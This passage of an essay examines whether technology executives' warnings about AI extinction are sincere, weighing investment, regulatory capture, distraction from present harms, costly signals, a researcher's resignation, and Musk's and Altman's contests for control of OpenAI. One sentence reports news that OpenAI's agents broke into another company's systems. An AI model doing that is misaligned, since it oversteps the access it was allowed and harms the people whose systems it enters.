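Part of this case depends on AGI being "almost entirely speculative", which was debatable in 2025 and is much harder to defend now. The rest doesn't depend on that, because an executive can also use a real technology to ask for more of other people's money than it justifies.

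It is much less clear that warnings have brought in any money. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT explains this better than any warning does. Its success drew in investors, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction, so the funding and the warnings increased together. Lovely argues in *Obsolete* that if AI companies ever needed fear to attract investors and engineers, they no longer do.

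The recruitment claim seems stronger. Researchers who are afraid of AI would rather work for someone who shares the fear, and a company that warns convincingly can hire them. But an executive who faked concern to recruit them would be taking a considerable risk, because the company would then have staff who believe the warnings and may act on them. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

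### Rules that burden smaller rivals

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, made it central to his case against the warners in June 2023. According to Fudzilla (2023), he wrote that large technology companies would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and freely available software.

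In a podcast the following month, Andreessen compared the campaign for AI rules to Prohibition (Fortune, 2023). The "Baptists" wanted to ban alcohol because they sincerely thought it was ruining America, while the "Bootleggers" wanted a ban because they would get rich selling illegal liquor. The comparison is better than a charge of lying because it accepts that many of the people who say they are afraid are sincere. However, it doesn't show which group Altman or Musk belongs to, and one man could belong to both.

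Yann LeCun, a French pioneer of modern AI who spent years as a researcher at Meta, formerly Facebook, has argued along similar lines. So has David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, who accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to sideline competitors through regulation, according to The Star. Each of the three has had a stake in the matter, through his investments, his employer or his politics. That doesn't make them wrong, but it would be odd to discount only the warners for their interests.

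The best evidence for the theory is Altman's request to Congress for regulation in May 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that he opposed regulatory capture but recommended licensing AI systems above a certain level of capability. A licence costs a start-up much more, relative to its size, than it costs a company with a large legal department. Fortune (2024) later reported that many people had been suspicious.

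#### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered a bill that tested the theory. SB 1047, sponsored by state senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for serious dangers and limit the ones they found. They would also have needed a way to shut a model down completely and a written safety plan, kept for as long as the model was available and for five years afterwards, Fortune (2024) reported. Most start-ups could not have spent enough on training for the bill to apply to them.

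Andreessen's theory suggests that the large companies which had warned about catastrophe should have been pleased. They split.

- OpenAI opposed the bill. It said that the bill could "stifle innovation" and that regulation was a job for the federal government.
- Google and Meta wrote to lawmakers against it. Google said that it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup (2024).
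- Anthropic gave it cautious support after lawmakers made changes, several of which the company had asked for.
- Musk supported it. He called it "a tough call" that would upset some people, and wrote that he had favored AI regulation for more than 20 years, as Fortune (2024) reported.

Lawmakers removed the bill's criminal penalties and a planned new regulator, and barred the state's attorney general from seeking civil penalties until a model had caused harm. They also lowered the legal standard from "reasonable assurance" of safety to "reasonable care", according to Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024). OpenAI still opposed the weakened bill. More than 130 start-up founders had also objected, as had Y Combinator, the investment firm that Altman used to run.

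Some employees disagreed with their employers about California's AI bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that staff at the leading companies signed a statement supporting it, as did Hinton and Rob Keele, the head of legal at xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that it might burden the state's AI companies and that it ignored the dangers of smaller, specialized models. His second objection is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of extinction produces rules that crush small companies, since he was complaining that this bill left them alone.

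A defender of the capture theory could reply that SB 1047 was the wrong kind of rule. It exempted small companies, so it didn't protect large ones from them, and that is why most of the large ones fought it. This is a fair reply, but if it is right, the theory's main prediction failed, because the people most afraid of AI backed a bill that was nearly useless for building a cartel.

Musk's motives for supporting the bill are harder to judge. Axios pointed out that he had called for a pause in AI development while continuing his own, often with fewer safeguards than his rivals. xAI was behind in 2024 and may have welcomed rules that slowed the leaders. But it was already building models large enough that the bill would probably have covered them, so he was supporting a burden on his own company. He announced his support in a post on X only a few days before the legislature's deadline, so it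 counts only a little in his favor.

#### Illinois in 2026

In 2026 the companies fought over an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected AI developers from liability for large-scale harm. It required them to have a public safety plan, but experts told Fortune (2026) that this was a markedly weak approach to corporate liability. A competing bill, SB 3261, would have held developers liable, including when a model caused a child's death or severe emotional distress.

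OpenAI lobbied for the liability shield, and Anthropic lobbied against it, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's spokesperson, Jamie Radice, said the company supported approaches that reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses "small and big" use the technology, PPC Land reported. Someone who feared that AI might kill a great many people would be very unlikely to want its makers' liability for mass deaths reduced. But the bill doesn't fit Andreessen's theory well either, because OpenAI was trying to lighten its own burden, as companies in every industry do, and could do so without burdening anyone else.

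Illinois adopted a different bill, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. It is the first state law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Here too, lawmakers who worried about catastrophe spared small companies most of the law's duties. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that most of these duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and that many begin only in 2028.

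Only a weaker version of the capture charge remains, which is that some executives call for regulation in general but oppose specific regulations. OpenAI's record in both states fits this. Bristow and colleagues describe a version in which a company avoids rules on the ordinary systems it already sells by calling for rules on extremely dangerous future ones. Anthropic's record fits less well, because the company ended up supporting one bill that would have bound it and opposing another that would have protected it.

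### Drawing attention from present harms

According to The Star, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, argues that the real danger from AI is already here, in job losses, wider surveillance and growing concentrations of power. On this view, executives who warn of catastrophe can avoid discussing these harms.

In June 2023, shortly after the extinction statement, the editors of *Nature* called fearmongering about existential risk "not constructive" and asked for attention to actual risks, as the reply *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on bias in AI, has called the warnings a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI. Émile P. Torres blames the warners for speeding up the race. Torres has also criticized longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a central moral concern, for accepting suffering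 today. Belsunces Gonçalves draws on that criticism to argue that concern about distant dangers takes attention away from urgent ones.

Meta has also used the argument that talk of extinction distracts from current harms. At about the time Meta was fighting SB 1047, Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said that current problems with AI deserved people's full attention and that many predictions about its future were speculative. Talk of current harms such as bias and surveillance can likewise distract from a bill about catastrophe.

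#### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument formally so that they could test each part. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment.
2. It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
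4. It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each effect, the philosophers asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives are prominent in policy discussions, but they found little evidence that AI companies consistently steer discussion toward the future. Executives were prominent in such discussions long before anyone worried about AI, and in tobacco and energy they used their position to play risks down. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a complaint in which whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A company would have little reason to do this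 if such warnings were good for business. As for politicians, Newsom vetoed the bill about catastrophe and signed several about deepfakes and other present problems.

They also reject the assumption that attention is fixed and that worrying about one danger therefore means worrying less about another. They consider the charge "largely unsupported" but accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to keep a superintelligence under control, and someone has to decide how much to spend on each.

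This paper is careful, and its three-part test is better than most of what either side had written. But some of its evidence, such as search trends and a few laws, is thin. Its finding about how companies frame discussion is also out of date, since OpenAI and Anthropic both spent much of 2026 talking about AI that improves itself. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The institute is not neutral on the question, though the paper's reasoning doesn't depend on who he works for.

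#### The experiments of Hoes and Gilardi

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether frightening stories about the future make people care less about the present. They recruited 10,800 participants for three online experiments: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

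Participants in the three main groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the topic would differ among the three groups. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

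The table gives the estimated effect of reading the existential-risk headlines. The adjusted *p*-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines did nothing, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What participants judged | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
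| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capacity to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines distracted people, the figures for immediate harm should be negative, but only one is. In May, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not recur in the larger June experiment. In all groups, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

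The experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or misinformation. But they measured only what people think just after reading a few headlines, not how a legislature spends its time or a foundation spends its money, which is where Whittaker's and Gebru's complaint is strongest. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes the same distinction. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

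### Cheap talk and costly signals

None of the four mechanisms distinguishes a frightened executive from a calculating one if both say the same things. Economists and political scientists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker gives up nothing by making it. A "costly signal" is an act that requires a sacrifice an insincere speaker would be unlikely to make. Henderson's example of cheap talk is posting online about a political issue, since anyone can write a couple of sentences of concern. Sincerity is hardest to judge when listeners know that the speaker could gain by misleading them. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* addresses this problem in international politics. Researchers at CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, have applied the idea of costly signals to governments and companies that develop AI.

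When warning about AI is good for business, a warning is only weak evidence that the speaker is sincere. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 200 technology executives sincerely fear AI, and 90 of them warn the public. Another 60 executives who don't fear AI also warn, because it helps their business. Of the 150 who warn, 90 are sincere, so hearing a warning should raise one's belief that the speaker is sincere from 50% to only 60%.

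Now suppose that 30 of the sincere executives do something expensive because of their fear, such as giving up a fortune, and that only 3 of the insincere ones do the same. Then 30 of the 33 who act, or 91%, are sincere. The sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than the warning because sincere executives are ten times as likely as insincere ones to make the sacrifice, but only one and a half times as likely to warn.

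| What the executive does | Sincere (of 100) | Insincere (of 100) | Chance of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| Makes the sacrifice | 30 | 3 | 91% |
| Does not make the sacrifice | 70 | 97 | 42% |
| Warns but makes no sacrifice | 63 | 58 | 52% |

(The last row assumes that, within each group, those who warn are no more likely than the others to make the sacrifice.)

Even most sincere people don't make great sacrifices, so the lack of one is only weak evidence of bad faith. When an executive warns loudly and gives up nothing, a careful listener learns almost nothing about whether the executive is sincere.

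By this standard, much of what the technologists have done, such as signing open letters, required little sacrifice. Musk could easily afford his $10 million gift in 2015, and it also earned him a reputation for foresight. Anthropic's proposal in June 2026 to suspend development applied only if no competitor took advantage of the pause. The Star said this condition was widely seen as nearly impossible to meet soon, and Anthropic gives up nothing until someone accepts the offer. Altman's decision to hold no shares in OpenAI looks like a greater sacrifice, as would the Anthropic founders' promise to give away most of their wealth, if they keep it.

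A costly signal is evidence that someone believes what he says. It isn't evidence that he is right.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, working on the first and largest stage of training AI models. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends, and that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Anticipating the obvious reply, he added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

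Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at above 10%. Axios reported that many people took his post for either a disastrous blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", because Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Critics more broadly accused Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would help them as the dominant companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

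The charge is weaker against Coxon than against almost anyone else. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, criticized Coxon but agreed that giving up the shares protected him from the accusation of profiting.

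Coxon belongs in the second row of the calculation, with some reservations. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he gave up shares he expected to receive but had not yet earned. He kept his OpenAI shares, which might rise in value if warnings do advertise AI, though he accused OpenAI of recklessness in the same post. A person can also gain from a famous resignation in other ways. If, given these reservations, an act like his is only five times as likely from a sincere person as from an insincere one, then starting from even odds there is still an 83% chance that he was sincere.

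#### What the critics of Coxon got right

The better objection to Coxon was that he gave no details. Forlini complained that he named no dangerous project that anyone could stop, published no emails and proposed no law. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said he wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, because he revealed nothing about them that the public didn't know. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about what the pressure to race would make it do later.

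All of this bears on how useful his warning was. A man can be vague and completely sincere.

The size of Coxon's audience also doesn't show whether he was more credible than Jan Leike or Mrinank Sharma, who said much the same thing when they resigned. Lichtenberg compared the three posts. Coxon's passed 100 million views within days, while Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in 2024, had 6.1 million and Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, had about one million. By September the public was already angry about data centers, and news that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems had made the danger seem less abstract. Lichtenberg also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one.

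#### What it implies about the executives

Coxon was not a billionaire, and his sacrifice is not direct evidence of anyone else's motives. But he also gave a firsthand account, writing that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to "sound sensible" and express fear in private. Axios reported that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said more senior employees were generally more concerned. About a year before Lovely's December 2024 article in Obsolete, an employee of a leading AI company told him that they had discussed the question privately with nearly everyone relevant. The employee did not think hype or regulatory capture was much of a motive, and said that it was "usually" a genuine concern.

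If these accounts are accurate, they contradict the marketing theory, since someone using fear as an advertisement would exaggerate it in public. But they are insiders' accounts of other insiders, and outsiders can't check them. Marks and Hubinger also worked for a company that was about to sell shares, though they took some risk in speaking. Sacks demanded that the government hold up Anthropic's offering until someone had investigated the claims, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Anthropic responded as companies usually do to bad publicity, saying that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, as City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported.

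The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* called the situation "not hypocrisy but a trap", in which everyone believes in the danger and nobody thinks he can stop alone. This is the race argument again, and Coxon's resignation shows that someone can share the fear and still reject the argument. The resignation doesn't show whether those who stayed did so for the reason they give, and even a sincere person with $14 billion in shares has an unusually strong incentive to find the race argument convincing.

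## The charge that the real aim was control

The third explanation is that these men really are afraid of AI, and each has concluded that he is the safest person to be in charge of it. That belief, like money, can make the race argument attractive.

Unlike a hypocrite, a man who fits this explanation believes his own warnings, and his fear is part of why he wants control. The race argument leaves him to judge who counts as careful and how much power a careful person needs, and nobody else can check either judgment. Motivated reasoning, the tendency to examine unwelcome conclusions harder than welcome ones, can lead him to decide both in his own favor without lying. He knows his own intentions but has to guess at his competitors', so he sees them as more dangerous than himself. The more dangerous AI seems, the more reason he sees to keep it out of their hands, though the danger is just as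 much a reason to keep it out of his.

A reasonable test is whether a technologist accepts the limits on himself that he wants for others, including limits he can't later remove. The evidence on Musk is unusually good because his lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's replies made many of the founders' private emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them in order.

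### The choice of a nonprofit

In the May 2015 email where he suggested getting to AI before Google, Altman also proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf. A month later he named five people to govern it: himself, Musk, Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They would use the technology for the good of the world, and when it wasn't obvious what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk replied, "Agree on all".

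That board never came about, but neither man seems to have found it odd that five very rich technologists should decide such questions for everyone else.

Musk cared about governance from the start. In October 2015 he told Altman that it was "critical" because he didn't want to pay for something that went in the wrong direction, according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. He was less sure about the legal form, and each side can quote him from that November. OpenAI (2024) cites an email in which he wrote that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. Field lists another in which he proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", a charity under American tax law.

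He was much more consistent about DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later he explained that he and the others had created OpenAI so that AI's power would be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", which is a fair standard to hold him to.

But the founders did not plan to give everything away. Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and should share the benefits without necessarily sharing the science. Musk answered, "Yup." If OpenAI kept the science to itself, who controlled the company would matter a great deal.

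### Musk's terms in 2017

By the summer of 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for the computers they needed. Sutskever thought that the hardware for AGI might cost nearly $10 billion. Musk, who had already told colleagues at Neuralink that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake, agreed that it needed a for-profit arm. In August, after OpenAI's software beat top human players at the video game Dota 2, he told the others that it was time for the next step. They then spent six weeks arguing about who would be in charge.

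Altman testified that Musk first asked for 90% of the shares and later came down, but never below a majority (Arab News, *Musk ‘wanted 90 percent’ of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial*). Musk argued that his share should reflect his being the largest donor. One draft from September gave him 51.2%, gave Altman, Brockman and Sutskever about 11% each, and left the rest for employees. Musk's money manager described it as Brockman and Sutskever's own proposal, so at that stage they were willing to give him a majority.

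Musk wrote on September 13 that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He wanted to appoint four directors, while his co-founders would appoint three. As investors and independent members joined, the board would grow to twelve seats, reducing his share of the votes from 57% to 33%, and perhaps to sixteen, reducing it to 25%, which he called his minimum comfort level. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* that he compared this in court to Tesla, where he once had a majority and now has about 15%. OpenAI replies that it had no assurance he would ever give up his majority on the board.

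Musk's own email supports OpenAI on this point. It included a rule that a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could keep a newcomer out. Under the rule as written, once Musk had filled his four seats, he could have held the board at seven members, and so kept control, for as long as he liked. He would have faced some pressure to add seats, since the company needed billions from other investors who would want them. The email was also a rough sketch, and Musk wrote that he was "super tired".

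In late August, Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk and his go-between with OpenAI, told him that co-founders Brockman and Sutskever would not drop one demand. They wanted an "ironclad" agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, with power spread more widely after the first two or three years. Musk called this "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their own company.

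Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only at the beginning but would not sign a contract saying so. When the others asked what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said that perhaps it should pass to his children, according to Altman's testimony in Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman was defending himself in a lawsuit, but the refusal to sign fits Musk's irritated reply to Zilis, which Musk wrote nine years before the trial.

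Musk and Altman both wanted to be chief executive. Brockman testified that Musk at first seemed open to Altman having the job, but in the end "said people needed to know he was in charge", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

### "Honest Thoughts"

On September 20, 2017, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They said they had been afraid to raise their concerns earlier. They badly wanted to work with Musk and would give up shares and personal control to do so, but they told him his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that, but they wrote that in the negotiation "you've shown to us that absolute control is extremely important to you". They shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create an AGI dictatorship, and argued that it was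 therefore a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

The two argued that even if Musk had good intentions in 2017, he might decide to keep his control once the company was close to AGI. They did not accuse him of lying about his fear of AI or of wanting to become a dictator.

They also had doubts about Altman. They credited him with standing up to Musk over the long-term control of AGI when they had not, but they could not fully trust his judgment because his reasons for wanting the chief executive's title kept changing. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. Altman told the court in 2026 that he had been thinking of running for governor of California (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He could have resisted Musk because he thought nobody should control AGI or because he wanted to be chief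 executive himself.

Musk answered nine minutes later that this was "the final straw". He said they could either leave and start something of their own or carry on with the nonprofit, but he would give no more money until they committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

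Musk testified that the others had gone back on their agreement and really wanted a for-profit company in which they owned as much as possible, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Brockman's private journal from that November partly supports this account. He wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that Musk could correctly say they hadn't been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit without him. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) responds that Brockman and Sutskever never accepted Musk's terms, so they broke no promise, and that they decided it would be wrong to remove him. This is a reasonable defense against the charge that they broke promises, but a weaker one against the charge that they concealed what they wanted.

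The two sides also disagree about why Musk stopped his donations. Brockman told the court that Musk did it to make the others give in, while Musk says he was losing confidence in them. He had begun holding back his usual $5 million a quarter in August, several weeks before the email that he called the final straw. When the others agreed to keep the nonprofit, he set conditions for resuming the payments. According to Piedmont Exedra, Brockman said that Musk wanted two more seats on the nonprofit's board and promises from the other three to stay for two years and not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. They did not agree, and he did not resume the payments. If Musk's only worry was that his co-founders might leave to form a start-up, the two promises would have been enough, but the extra board seats would also have given him more power over the charity.

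### The Tesla proposal and Musk's departure

Musk next tried to persuade the others to move OpenAI into Tesla. OpenAI says he offered a starting budget of a billion dollars, which would then grow. On January 31, 2018, he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a researcher he had hired from OpenAI to work at Tesla, suggested that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". Musk forwarded the suggestion, calling it "exactly right" and adding that even then the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small but not zero.

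Brockman wanted to expand OpenAI instead. He wrote that it must be unwilling to destroy the world in a close race, since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". (In the same message he described the moral high ground as OpenAI's "biggest tool", so he was thinking about its reputation too.)

The Tesla plan is hard to reconcile with Musk's wish, less than two years earlier, that no one company or person should control AI. It would have put OpenAI inside a company that he ran and that owed a duty to its shareholders. Sutskever and Brockman had raised that duty as a problem in September, when they expected Musk to use Tesla to buy a chip company for the project. Someone who accepts the race argument could still defend him, because a laboratory that loses badly to Google does not spread power to anyone. Musk was also right about the cost, as OpenAI later took $13 billion from Microsoft.

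Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. In its first public reply to his lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) said that he planned to build a competitor inside Tesla and wished the others well in raising billions their own way. Musk said he left because he no longer trusted the people he was funding. According to The American Bazaar, Altman testified that he offered Musk a chance to invest in 2019 and that Musk refused because he "would no longer invest in any startups he didn't control". The trial did not settle whose account is right, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and never ruled on the merits (Fortune, 2026).

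Musk does badly on the test even in the version of events most favorable to him. He said his control would be temporary, and he may have meant it. But he offered his co-founders only an expectation that he would give it up, even though he wanted a guarantee against Hassabis.

### Altman's dismissal and return

Altman had the stronger case in that argument in 2017, and the structure OpenAI adopted after Musk left seemed consistent with his position. A nonprofit board controlled the new for-profit company and could dismiss its chief executive. In June 2023 Altman told an interviewer that the board could fire him and that this was important.

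The board removed Altman on November 17, 2023, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, a director, later testified that the cause was a pattern of behavior "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", rather than any single thing, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Sutskever, also a director, had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he had written a 52-page document that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, according to *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (Reuters, 2026).

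The dismissal lasted five days. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them along with Altman. The remaining directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever changed sides and signed the letter asking for Altman's return. He testified that he did this because he didn't want the company to be destroyed. He did not withdraw what he had written about Altman's honesty.

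Altman denies deceiving anyone and speaks of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the board never clearly told him what the lack of candor was, and he called its conduct "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. The directors probably handled the ouster badly, because they gave the public one vague phrase and had no answer ready when the staff revolted.

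OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary but not the full report. The lawyers concluded that the old board had fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but too hastily and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board when the review ended. The summary counts against the popular story that the directors fired him to stop a dangerous AI. It did not settle whether he had lied to them. The committee that oversaw the review consisted of two directors who had joined under the deal that brought him back.

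Altman told the court that he had been willing to return only if the old board left and the new one was "stable" and "would work with me". Toner and Sutskever lost their seats. Someone who felt wrongly dismissed would understandably ask for these terms, and he could not have got them without the staff's support. But the board's power to remove him was the main check on him, and any later board knows that three of the four directors who used it were off the board within days.

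The check still exists on paper, since OpenAI describes the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, as controlling the company. But Altman is chief executive of both. At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he could fire himself, and he eventually answered, "I have no present intent of doing so." The question was slightly unfair, because the board would make that decision.

Altman's case is less clear than Musk's. He agreed in advance to a limit on his power, which Musk would not do, but did not accept it when the board enforced it. A desire for control also explains his conduct better than money does. He owns no OpenAI shares directly, though he confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator.

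### Musk's "robot army"

Musk made a similar demand at Tesla, this time in public. In January 2024 he wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25% of the votes, and that he would otherwise prefer to build such products elsewhere. On a call with investors in October 2025, he asked whether shareholders could simply remove him one day if he built an "enormous robot army" of Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is developing. He said he would not feel comfortable building it without at least "a strong influence" over it. The next month shareholders approved a pay plan that could raise his stake to roughly a quarter of the company if Tesla meets very ambitious targets.

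Musk had named the same figure, 25%, as his minimum at OpenAI in 2017, which gives some support to his claim that he wanted lasting influence there but only temporary control. He also told the Tesla investors that he should not have so many votes that they couldn't fire him if he went insane, so he accepts a limit in principle. But a quarter of the votes gives its holder a lot of power in a company with many small shareholders who often don't vote. His offer also carried a threat, because he already owned xAI, and investors who refused him the votes could expect Tesla's AI work to go to a company where he had more power.

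Musk presented this as a matter of safety, and perhaps it is. A hostile shareholder who took over a very large number of robots would be dangerous. So would Musk if he changed for the worse, and his only answer to that risk is a promise that shareholders could still outvote him.

### The ordinary explanation

Founders usually want control of what they build and pay for, whether or not they are afraid of it. Mark Zuckerberg has kept a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin have done the same at Google's parent company, without needing to cite a risk of human extinction.

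Much of Musk's behavior fits this explanation. Brockman noted in his journal that Musk had expected to be one donor among several and had ended up providing 70% of the cash. By OpenAI's account, Musk also said that he had suffered in the past from not having full control. In November 2015 he remarked with relief that he could do pretty much what he wanted at SpaceX because it was private. Since he runs his rocket and car companies this way, he would probably have asked for the same control at OpenAI whatever it made. Altman's insistence on a board that would work with him is ordinary too, as most chief executives want that.

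The emails are good evidence that Musk wanted control but much weaker evidence that he wanted it because he feared AI. Even if he wanted control for the reasons founders usually do, that doesn't excuse him. OpenAI's founders had chosen an unusual structure because they thought AGI was too dangerous for the usual kind of ownership, and Musk wrote that its board might end up "deciding the fate of the world". If he believed that, he should have given up the normal privileges of a founder. He may have reasoned his way to an exception for himself or made one without noticing.

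Sutskever and Brockman, the two men who objected to Musk, made the clearest admission of motivated reasoning in the correspondence. They wrote in "Honest Thoughts" that the prospect of making money within two or three years had driven their decisions and was why they had not pressed Musk on control: "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" They said they had realized their mistake only the day before, as they were about to make their final commitment.

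## Altman's change from warning to reassurance

Altman's public statements can also be used to test whether money shaped what a warner said. He has talked about AI's dangers for more than eleven years, first as an investor without an AI company of his own, then as head of a research laboratory, and since late 2022 as head of one of the best-known companies in the world. If he warned because it was good for business, he should have warned most when he had the most to sell. For about two and a half years he did roughly the opposite, and in 2026 he changed again.

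### Warnings up to the summer of 2023

In 2015 Altman thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out badly than well unless people worked to prevent it. He wrote that it might solve many of humanity's problems, but that this was "not the default case". He wanted governments to pay for safety research and to require that the first such system have a built-in rule against harming humanity. He admitted that nobody knew how to write that rule. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* he called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept that such AI would be very dangerous and then dismiss it as impossible or far away.

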